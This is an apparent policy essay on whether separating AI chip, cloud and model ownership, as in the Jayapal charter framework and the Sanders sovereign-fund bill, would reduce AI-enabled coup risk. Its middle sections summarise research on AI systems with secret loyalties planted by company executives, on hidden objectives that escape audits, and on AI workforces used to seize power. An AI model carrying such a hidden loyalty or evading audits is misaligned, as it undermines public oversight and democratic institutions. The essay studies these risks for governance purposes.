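# Would separating AI chips, cloud computing and models reduce the risk of AI-enabled concentration of power?

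## What separating the AI stack means, and the two harms it might prevent

The "AI stack" is an industry term for the chain of products behind an AI service. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nvidia designs the best-known chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services fill data centres with chips and rent out the processing power, known as compute. Developers such as Anthropic use compute to train and run models; a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Applications are the products people use directly, such as Cursor, a programming assistant from Anysphere. A question typed into ChatGPT in 2024 passed through all four layers. The application sent it to OpenAI's model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips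 designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

One company can own several of the four layers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes the cloud layer as an oligopoly whose customers find it hard to leave, and treats vertical integration (one company owning successive stages of production) as the key to the model layer. Vertical integration is also spreading to applications. SpaceX bought Anysphere in June 2026 for $60 billion in stock, and TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) explains the deal as an infrastructure owner securing an outlet for its compute. Structural separation would forbid a company in one layer from owning, or being owned by, a company in another.

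Policymakers could separate the AI stack at different points. Narechania and Sitaraman think the most useful separation is between the cloud and everything above it, and they would let one company own both chips and cloud if regulators decided that the combination gave better service. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that considering only chips, cloud and models is too narrow, because the AI build-out also depends on energy and other critical inputs. A law that covered only those three layers would still let a model developer buy its own power stations.

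### Structural separation and its weaker relatives

An early example of separation is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying goods for any company in which they held a stake, with one commodity exempt, so that they had no freight of their own to favour. Telecoms regulators later developed forms of separation that vary in strictness. FiberCop, an Italian network operator, defines the strictest form as no significant common ownership between the separated businesses, plus a ban on either re-entering the other's market. Without the ban, a cloud company that sold its model developer could immediately start building another.

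Milder forms of separation leave ownership unchanged. Accounting separation requires the business to keep separate books. Functional separation puts it in its own division, behind an internal firewall and sometimes with outside directors on the division's board. Legal separation turns it into a subsidiary of the same parent. Britain tried accounting separation and then functional separation for its broadband network, but both proved inadequate, and the regulator, Ofcom, moved to legal separation in 2017. The OECD's *Lines of Business Restrictions* (2020), a background note for competition officials, suggests that even legal separation may not be enough, because the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary still have to consider the same shareholders' interests.

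An equal-access duty instead lets a company keep both businesses but requires it to serve all customers, including its own subsidiary, on equal terms. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001) distinguishes a company's ability to shut out rivals, which access rules limit, from its incentive to do so, which separate ownership removes. Narechania and Sitaraman add that separation is easier to enforce, because ownership of a forbidden business is easier to detect than favouritism in the details of service and price.

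They also note that an independent cloud company can still refuse some customers or charge them prohibitive prices, so they treat equal-access duties as a useful complement to separation. These duties make sense for fair competition, but they are awkward if the aim is to stop somebody from seizing power, because the cloud company should then be free to turn customers away. Equal-access rules usually allow some exceptions, and much would depend on how a legislature worded those exceptions.

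### Market power and decisive capability

That awkwardness comes from a difference between two harms that arguments about "Big Tech and AI" tend to run together.

Market power is the ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing customers. The usual evidence for it is prices, market shares and what happens to excluded competitors. Decisive capability is AI capability so far ahead of everyone else's that its holder could take or keep political power against opposition. Assessing it requires asking what the holder could do if the police, the army, the courts and rival companies all resisted, and prices don't help answer that.

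Either harm can occur without the other, as two invented companies illustrate. Suppose that Larch runs the only cloud on which a country's hospitals can use their diagnostic software. It raises its prices by 40 per cent, and the hospitals pay because moving would take them years. Larch has great market power, but anybody can license the models in its data centres, and the police would arrest its chief executive if she tried to overthrow the government. Now suppose that Rowan, a developer, has 3 per cent of the market for AI models and a dozen cheaper competitors. On its own premises it also has a secret model that can seize control of the autonomous weapons the country's army relies on, and its rivals are a year behind. Rowan overcharges nobody, so a competition authority would have no reason to investigate it.

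In practice, each harm can feed the other. Companies can use their profits to buy chips and hire lobbyists, and Narechania and Sitaraman warn that an AI oligopoly would give a few rich companies influence over politics and public information. That is a serious worry, but it concerns influence within a working democracy, where opponents can still regulate the companies or vote out the politicians who favor them.

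Distinguishing the two harms matters when choosing a remedy. The OECD's recommendation asks governments to weigh how separation would affect competition, investment, and the quality and cost of regulation, along with the cost of the transition and the lost benefits of integration. Milder rules often do well by these criteria. The OECD note cites a 2018 simulation by Crawford and colleagues of 26 mergers between regional sports networks and television distributors. Integration raised welfare on average, and effective access rules raised it further, mostly by preventing the exclusion of rivals in 4 cases and price rises averaging 18 per cent in the other 22. Sports television is very different from AI. Analyses of this kind also leave out the chance of a coup, so an economist could rightly reject separation as a remedy for high cloud prices without settling whether it is justified on political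 grounds.

Legislatures have sometimes required separation for reasons beyond fair competition. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) shows that past separations also aimed to keep systems resilient and media diverse, among other goals. Preventing a seizure of power would fit among these goals, though a separation rule would have to do much more to achieve it.

### How AI could stand in for a coup's accomplices

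A coup usually needs many people to go along with it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Drawing on the scholar Naunihal Singh, he describes a military coup as a matter of managing expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, which is why plotters capture radio stations. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest do nothing because they can't tell what their colleagues think. Even then, the new rulers need a functioning society. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the regime gave way to a more democratic one.

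Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, hacking, strategy and persuasion, far beyond what existed at the time. They describe three risk factors.

One harm is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper, but AI systems that replace them will do whatever their training makes them do. This could happen openly. In one scenario, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first when they conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

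Secret loyalties are harder to spot, because an AI system with one appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. The paper's main concern is the head of an AI company, who could tell the company's in-house AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until one controlled military equipment. Auditors might miss the loyalty because their AI tools are weaker than the developer's, or because they lack access to the model's internals and training data.

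The remaining factor is exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup. The paper argues that if everybody had these capabilities, different groups could keep one another in check. It predicts that access will become concentrated both between projects and within them. Between projects, rising costs reduce the number of competitors, a government may pool everything into one programme, and the first developer to automate AI research may get far ahead of the others. Within a project, executives may restrict the best models on security grounds and replace the researchers who would otherwise have used them. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and that gap matters more as progress speeds up. Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or ministry has adopted AI, since its holder could design and build weapons in secret, or use superhuman advice on strategy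 and propaganda to carry out a conventional coup. Once an army relies widely on autonomous weapons, the holder could also hack them.

The factors also reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can use it to plant secret loyalties more easily, and a large technical lead makes it unlikely that outsiders could find them.

### What a change of ownership could reach

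Ownership seems to matter most for exclusive access. A developer that rents its compute relies on a cloud provider that knows roughly how much the developer uses and could cut it off. A provider with no model of its own also has good reason to rent to several developers, which might keep some rivals close behind the leader if they can afford the compute. Neither effect reduces concentration of power inside a company, because a chief executive can lock her own researchers out of the best model as easily in a rented data centre as in one the company owns.

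A cloud company that only rents machines to an AI developer is poorly placed to detect secret loyalties in the developer's models. Forethought cites an auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams with access to the training data found an objective that the experimenters had planted in a model, while a team that could only put questions to the model failed. The cloud company would ordinarily have even less information than the team that failed. Having several developers' systems monitor each other would help more, but that depends on how many independent developers there are, regardless of who owns the chips. Forethought warns that an army with many suppliers is still exposed if all of them build their products with one developer's AI.

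Separating the stack would be less likely to prevent openly loyal AI workforces. These depend on how AI is procured, trained and commanded, and a head of state could buy robots that obey only him without owning shares in a chip company.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies that follow the same pattern. They want contracts and the documents that govern model behaviour to require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. They also want technical enforcement: guardrails, audits for hidden objectives, and security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives. Finally, they want to spread power by making capabilities and compute use visible to outsiders, sharing access with legislators, auditors and others, and avoiding a single centralised project unless other risks make one necessary.

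Separation appears briefly in that last group. The authors recommend "encouraging vertical disintegration", which is much weaker than a ban. A footnote gives the examples of supporting organisations that specialise in adapting models and selling access to them, and discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. The authors instead single out contracts between AI companies and governments as particularly promising. These contracts would give each side bargaining power, including a veto over especially dangerous projects.

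### Four conditions for separation to help

The veto is the right thing to focus on. Separate ownership might lower the risk in roundabout ways, by keeping more developers in business for instance, but its direct contribution is to create a veto point, an independent party whose refusal would stop a plan. For that to work, four conditions have to hold:

1. The route to power runs through owning several layers.
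2. An independent owner can see the danger and refuse to take part.
3. The refused party cannot turn to another supplier or use what it already holds.
4. The rule takes effect in time.

Each can fail on its own. The rule doesn't constrain a plotter who needs only one layer, or who controls the others through contracts or public office. An honest, independent owner may still not notice the danger. At the time of the Forethought paper, developers had no duty to publish what their internally used models could do, and a compute bill shows how much was used but little about what it was used for. The owner may also see the danger but be unable to act because of an equal-access duty, a government order or dependence on the customer's money.

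The condition about other suppliers is in tension with ordinary competition policy. Ten cloud providers competing for customers would do a lot to lower prices, but a customer refused by one could try the other nine. A developer that has already trained its model, or bought a large stock of chips, may also be able to continue for some time without help from any supplier.

Separation could come too late. In the paper's scenario, a company's AI has automated its own development and then most other work, and the company has built a large base of factories and robots. When the government finally tries to break up the company over monopoly power, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones and declares himself head of state. The scenario is extreme, but delay is a real problem. Britain tried two inadequate forms of separation on its broadband network before trying a third,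 and there was little urgency in that case. The time available for AI depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast capability rises once AI does much of the work of improving AI.

No country has yet separated an AI stack by law. In the United States, separation was still a proposal on 4 December 2026, when *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reported on it. Because we can't compare outcomes before and after a separation, the evidence has to come from cases that test one condition or another.

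## Two American proposals: the National AI Charter Act and the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

In 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed "structural separation" for AI companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, would separate companies that own AI infrastructure from companies that own AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would separate AI businesses from all other businesses, but would still let one company own chips, cloud computing and models. He would also give a public fund half of the AI companies' shares. Only Sanders's plan exists as a bill.

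Jayapal's idea has a longer history. In 2021 she introduced the bipartisan Ending Platform Monopolies Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as an attempt to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill, but it never became law. Narechania and Sitaraman applied similar reasoning to AI in a paper they first circulated in 2023. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, also argued for separating the layers. In September 2025 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, published a blueprint for regulating the cloud.

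Most of this work starts from market power. AI Now puts more weight on political power than the Vanderbilt scholars do, but it focuses mainly on lobbying, control of information and influence over officials. Jayapal's concerns are broader. Her Capitol Forum article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), opens with the death of a 19-year-old who had relied on ChatGPT for advice about drugs, then discusses surveillance, lost jobs, monopoly, AI that escapes human control and AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. She wants to take power away from "a handful of tech billionaires", but she doesn't list a coup among the dangers.

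### The charter framework

Jayapal released the National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. It is a legislative framework, which describes what a bill would contain, and she had not introduced a bill by early December. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. All charters would need to be approved again every ten years.

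Under the separation rule, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Broadband Breakfast reports that Jayapal wants the rule to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. A company could still own both chips and cloud, as Narechania and Sitaraman would also allow, so Google could keep designing chips for its own data centres if it gave up its models.

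The framework would also prohibit companies from sharing board members, holding shares in each other or making exclusive bundling deals. Without these bans, companies could use contracts and minority stakes to recreate much of the integration that the separation had removed. The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how closely contracts can tie two companies together. Chartered companies also could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.

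Asked at a conference in Washington on 1 December, Jayapal said that Amazon Web Services, part of the largest company in her district, would have to keep either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems and divest the other. Saxena compares her plan to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929. The comparison also shows a weakness of separation, which lasts only as long as later legislatures want it to. Congress repealed the Act's main barriers in 1999.

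The framework does not define "AI company", and almost everything else in it depends on that definition. If only model developers count, Amazon could sell its Nova models and keep both its cloud and retail businesses. If infrastructure companies also count, Amazon Web Services would need its own charter, and Amazon would have to give up either its cloud or its retail business even after selling Nova. The definition would also determine whether a hospital that trains a diagnostic model needs federal permission.

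The word "company" is just as important. If the rule applied to each subsidiary separately, a parent could comply on paper by putting its data centres in one subsidiary and its models in another. This would amount to the legal separation that Ofcom chose for British broadband. Jayapal's answer about Amazon suggests that she wants divestment, but to require that, a bill would have to count ownership through parents and major shareholders.

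The table applies the framework to eight companies, assuming that it covers parent companies and requires real divestment. The third column includes the ban on search, social media and retail, which would also apply to infrastructure companies if they needed charters.

| Company | If it kept infrastructure, it would give up | If it kept AI systems, it would give up | Shareholdings and shared leaders in doubt |
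|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini and its other models | Its cloud, data centres and AI chips; Search; probably YouTube | Its stake in Anthropic |
| Amazon | Its Nova models and AI assistants | Amazon Web Services and its AI chips; its retail business | Its stake in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Its own models and Copilot | Azure and its AI chips; Bing; LinkedIn | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Meta | Its models and AI assistant | Its data centres and AI chips; Facebook and Instagram | Its stake in Scale AI, a data supplier |
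| SpaceX | Grok and Cursor | Its data centres; the social network X | Elon Musk's role at Tesla, if Tesla is an AI company |
| Nvidia | Its Nemotron models | Its chip business, which is most of the company | Its stakes in AI developers and cloud companies |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and its models, which are most of the company | Its chip designs and any data centres it owns; perhaps ChatGPT's search function | Stakes that Microsoft and Nvidia hold in it |
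| Anthropic | Claude, which is most of the company | Any data centres it owns | Stakes that Amazon and Google hold in it |

Google would face the hardest choice because it would lose either its models or the search and cloud businesses that fund them. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up little because they rent most of their compute, though both would lose wealthy shareholders. The framework would burden companies that own several layers much more than it would burden specialist developers, regardless of which had the more dangerous model.

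#### Testing and checks inside the company

Much of the framework does not concern ownership, and some of these parts look more useful against a seizure of power than the separation rule. Each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to a board that includes a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. A chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in the next model would therefore have to fool or recruit several people with a duty to look for problems.

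Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would also have to prove its safety in an isolated government facility and win federal approval. A developer that kept its best model for itself might never need that approval. The framework would also let officials and certified nonprofits test systems "in use", so a bill could close this gap, but it would have to state explicitly that internal deployment counts as use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenarios start with models that outsiders have never seen, and a company with such a model would have a strong incentive to argue that it hadn't released anything.

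### Separation in the Sanders bill

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. His starting point is ownership of the wealth: he argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the proceeds and have a say in how companies develop it. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses. It uses one definition for all of them, and the definition takes in:

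- data centres that run AI at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need
- chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI
- the development, distribution or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations
- research on advanced robotics and its manufacture

Section 4 would require each covered company to complete "structural separation" within 90 days. The company could not run, own, lend to or finance any business outside that definition. No entity in another business could own it. It could not share officers or directors with a company outside the AI industry, or enter a joint venture with one.

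Chips, data centres, models and robots all fall inside the definition, so none of this separates them from one another, and a single company could still own them all. Google would have to split its search engine from its AI business, but the new AI company could keep the chips, the cloud and Gemini. SpaceX would have to separate its rockets from its data centres and Grok, and Nvidia would have to spin off the chips it sells to video gamers.

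Sanders's rules on shared directors and joint ventures have the same gap. They apply only to dealings with companies outside AI, so a chip company and a model developer could share a director or build a data centre together. Other antitrust law restricts shared directors between competitors, but a chip designer and its customer usually aren't competitors. Jayapal's framework would ban these links between chip companies and model developers.

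Section 4 requires companies to separate their businesses so that the public receives a stake in only the AI part, according to a summary that accompanies the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The separation defines what the fund would own. It does not create an independent cloud company that could refuse to serve a dangerous developer, so it fails the first of the four conditions.

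Some of the drafting would also cause trouble. Section 4 doesn't define "held by". Taken literally, the ban on holders with other businesses could exclude investment companies, and perhaps the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. The 90-day deadline is very short for dividing companies the size of Google, which serves ordinary customers and AI customers from some of the same buildings. Separating slowly wouldn't postpone the tax, which would be due at the deadline regardless.

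### A public shareholder with half the votes

Section 3 of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is the part that could restrain a company's leadership. Each covered company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to leave the government with 50 per cent of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the sovereign wealth fund, and a founder who had held 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30 per cent. The tax would apply to each class of share separately, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. Later share issues would trigger further tax. A company that underpaid would have to hand over shares until the fund had 60 per cent.

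A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and name as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority. It would also win many contested votes, because other shareholders rarely all vote the same way. Its directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

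According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders wants that control to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no", which goes further than the public wealth fund that OpenAI has suggested. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* argues that billionaires should not decide the future of AI behind closed doors. He proposes instead a commission that is appointed by elected politicians and publishes its votes.

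The commission would be a stronger veto point against a rogue chief executive than an independent cloud company would be. Unlike a cloud provider, a director can ask what the company's best internal model can do, who has access to it and who checked its training. The chief executive could lie or keep the work within a small group. But a chief executive whom the directors caught plotting could not simply switch to a different shareholder, as a developer can switch to a different cloud.

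The fund would also benefit from the success of the companies it was supposed to restrain. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so a 5 per cent annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan combines major government control over the companies with incentives to make sure they never fail. The bill forbids the fund to bail companies out, but this answers only part of the objection. The fund could not sell shares to pay for its distributions, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, though he concedes that many AI companies make no profit. If the fund's commissioners voted to hold back a lucrative model, they could therefore reduce the payment to every American.

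#### Coordinating competitors, or slowing them down

A shareholder that owned half of every major AI company could easily turn them into a cartel. The bill therefore forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete, or in any way that has that effect.

That prohibition is hard to reconcile with one of Sanders's main arguments, that the public must be able to slow AI down. Suppose the commission became worried about automated AI research and voted at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's new AI company to delay their next models by six months. This would look like coordination of competitors, even if every vote were based on public safety. If the courts treated it as coordination, the commission could restrain companies only one at a time, and each could reasonably complain that its rivals would overtake it. If the courts allowed an exception for safety,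 a commission with worse motives could use it too.

The clause also leaves out companies that don't compete with each other. A chip company and a model developer operate in different markets, so the clause would not prevent the commission from pressing Nvidia to favour one developer's orders over another's. This is a large omission because the bill leaves all the layers of the stack in common ownership.

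### Whether the commission could stay independent

The commission's value as a veto point depends on its independence from the president. Under the bill, commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, contains the same words, as quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

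On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without such cause. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which such protections relied. Chief Justice Roberts said, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it". *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies* (Schonfeld, 2026) reports that the ruling affects roughly two dozen multi-member agencies.

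The Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whom the president still cannot fire at will, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026). Even with this exception, the Sanders commission's removal clause would probably not survive a challenge. Defenders could argue that the commission resembles the Federal Reserve because it manages assets and needs insulation from elections. That argument seems weak because the commission would be a new body inside the Treasury, with power over the management of private companies and no comparable history of independence.

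The other safeguards help, but less than they first appear to. Sanders's office says commissioners would come from a bipartisan list that Congress provides. Under the bill's text, the Senate majority leader would submit the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House the lists for three, and one party often holds both offices. Senior members of the minority would have a right to be consulted only on the five seats other than chair and vice-chair. No party could hold more than four of the seven seats, but four is a majority. The bill also doesn't stagger the terms, so most of the first commission would leave at about the same time.

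A president who could fire commissioners at will would still need Congress's lists and the Senate's consent to replace them. But the bill sets no quorum, so he could dismiss the members who opposed him and try to work through those who remained. The threat of dismissal alone might make commissioners comply. A court could also find that the lists interfere with the president's constitutional power to nominate, which would leave the Senate as the main check on new members.

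The bill's transparency rules would help the public notice abuse. The commission would publish its votes every quarter and report each year on the actions it had directed in the boardroom. But the annual reports would leave out material information that the companies had not made public, which would usually include a secret model's capabilities. Commissioners would also have to give up shares in AI companies and stay out of the industry for five years after leaving the commission, rules that protect against bribery by companies much better than against orders from a president.

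The Senate is very unlikely to act on the sovereign wealth fund bill before it lapses in January 2027, when the current Congress ends. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists the bill as S. 4825, with one sponsor and no action since it was introduced and referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the same day. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so a new version might get further, but Trump could veto it.

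The broader idea of public stakes has more support than the bill does. Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and Columbia Gorge News reports that in June 2026 he called a government stake in AI companies a possible "partnership with the American public". Sanders dismisses such ideas as offering the government 5 per cent of profits in place of real ownership. A small stake without votes would do little to restrain companies, but it would give a president far less power to abuse than the bill would.

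### The power to set the terms

Both plans take power from company executives and give it to federal officials. Supporters can fairly reply that the public didn't elect the executives who hold this power now. In the press release *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), Jayapal's office also argues that AI can cause harm too quickly for enforcement after the fact, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter companies from repeating it. This would clearly be right if a company were preparing to seize power, because nobody would be able to fine it afterwards.

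Jayapal's proposal would make permission to operate conditional and require companies to maintain emergency shutdown systems that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. An inspector with this power would be a much more reliable veto point than a cloud company that might prefer to keep its customer. The inspector wouldn't have to persuade other suppliers to refuse as well, and the order would also apply to data centres the developer owned.

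The inspectors could aid a plot if the plotters included the people who give them orders. A president planning to stay in office illegally could shut down every developer except one that had agreed to help. That developer would then have exclusive access to advanced AI, which separation is supposed to prevent. The president could use a safety violation as the pretext, and outsiders might struggle to disprove the claim if the evidence were secret.

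Charter approval is a slower means of control. Jayapal presents national bank charters as her model, but a federal agency grants those, and requiring large companies to seek approval from Congress would make the process more political. Congressional votes do have the advantage of being public and requiring many people to agree. But Congress normally makes binding decisions by passing laws, which the president can veto. In 1832, Congress voted to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal, and the bank lost its federal charter four years later.

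Jackson's veto destroyed the bank, but a modern president might prefer to use the threat of non-renewal to control an AI developer. As renewal approached, he could ask for a model that favoured his party or accepted orders from his staff without legal checks. The developer might comply, since refusal could end its business. Governments can already pressure AI companies, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense over military use showed, but a charter would extend that pressure to companies that sell the government nothing. Renewal every ten years would limit how often a president could do this to any one company, but if many companies received their first charters together, all their renewals could fall under one administration.

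The framework offers some protection against this. It would leave state and local laws in force, so state prosecutors could still act if federal officials did not. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the charter authority. Nonprofits could test systems, and union and public-interest directors would sit on company boards, which would put them in a good position to warn of problems. As the framework stands, however, the council could only advise, and the Supreme Court's ruling would probably let a president dismiss the heads of the new authority at will.

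Sanders's fund would concentrate influence in a different way, by giving all the large developers the same half-owner. The fund's directors could discourage the developers from checking one another's systems for secret loyalties. The ban on coordination mainly covers competitive conduct, and it probably would not cover a decision to avoid inspecting a rival's model too closely.

Both plans protect better against a chief executive than against a president, and the Sanders bill is the weaker of the two against a president. Jayapal's framework would keep infrastructure and systems under separate owners, so a president who wanted to use them together would have to get both sets of owners to comply. He could do that with the charter powers, but more people would have a chance to refuse. Under the Sanders bill, one commission could influence the chip company, the cloud and the developer through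 its directors.

Congress could reduce the danger without giving up public control. It could stagger commissioners' terms, require a quorum and have a court review any shutdown order within days. A larger change would be to divide the shares among many public owners. According to the findings in the Sanders bill, six states already run sovereign wealth funds, which together hold more than $300 billion. If funds like these owned the shares, a president could not fire the people who vote the shares.

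## OpenAI and Anthropic: leading model developers that rent their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic already operate much as structural separation would require. Each builds frontier models and rents nearly all its compute from cloud companies. In an essay, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib recount how both companies overtook Google (Goldstein and Salib, 2026). In 2017 Google had looked far better placed than any newcomer, because it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and its own data centres.

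OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest thing to a natural experiment on separation, though a flawed one. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia all hold shares in one or both companies. A strict separation rule would have forbidden those investments, and the two developers might have grown more slowly without them. Google also hasn't fallen far behind them. Still, the case is good evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without owning a chip or cloud business. A company that wanted to use the best model to seize power could build it without breaking a separation rule, so the first of the four conditions would fail.

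Both companies have begun to move into the lower layers. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own AI chips with Broadcom, and Anthropic announced a month later that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's compute, reported that Anthropic also planned to buy many TPUs, Google's AI chips. But in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) still described the two as owning very little of the hardware they use. A separation rule would make them drop these plans and keep renting, as they did to reach the frontier.

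### How much compute they use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer uses for research, training and inference (running finished models for users), regardless of who owns it. It measures compute in H100e, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic used 1 million or more. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e by then. Epoch assumes that a new chip takes about three months to install, which leaves 16 million in operation. If installation took six months, only 12 million would be in operation, and the two developers' share would be a third larger.

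The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's disclosures that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold that year. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of 1,500-watt and 1,000-watt chips in a year when OpenAI added 100 megawatts, Epoch would assign 60 megawatts to the first type and 40 to the second, enough for 40,000 of each. Epoch then weights each chip by its speed relative to an H100. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first estimate.

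Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it rests on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud compute. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, might explain the difference. The Project Rainier campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e on its own, so a total above a million is plausible.

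Epoch's September update covers five developers:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, some rented |
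| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly parent company |

Together the five used about 38 per cent of the 16 million H100e in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18 per cent. Ownership was much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

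### How two tenants could end up with most of the compute

The two developers' share may not stay small. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI offers what it calls a naïve illustration of where this could lead. Suppose the two companies start with a joint share of 20 per cent and keep quadrupling their compute every year while the world total keeps tripling. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after *t* years it is

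20% × (4/3)^*t*

which gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. The squeeze on everybody else comes late. In the first year the rest of the world's compute would still grow by 175 per cent, but in the fifth it would grow by only 28 per cent. A few months into the sixth year the formula passes 100 per cent, so the trend has to break by then.

Demand was still growing fast enough in 2026 to sustain the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. In November, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year.

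A shortage of money or chips is most likely to stop this growth. The industry was on course to invest nearly $1 trillion in chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and this was already taking up most of the operating profits of the biggest cloud companies. Once OpenAI and Anthropic used most of the world's compute, their share could grow no further and their compute could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch calculates that for their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Google could also keep more of its own chips for DeepMind.

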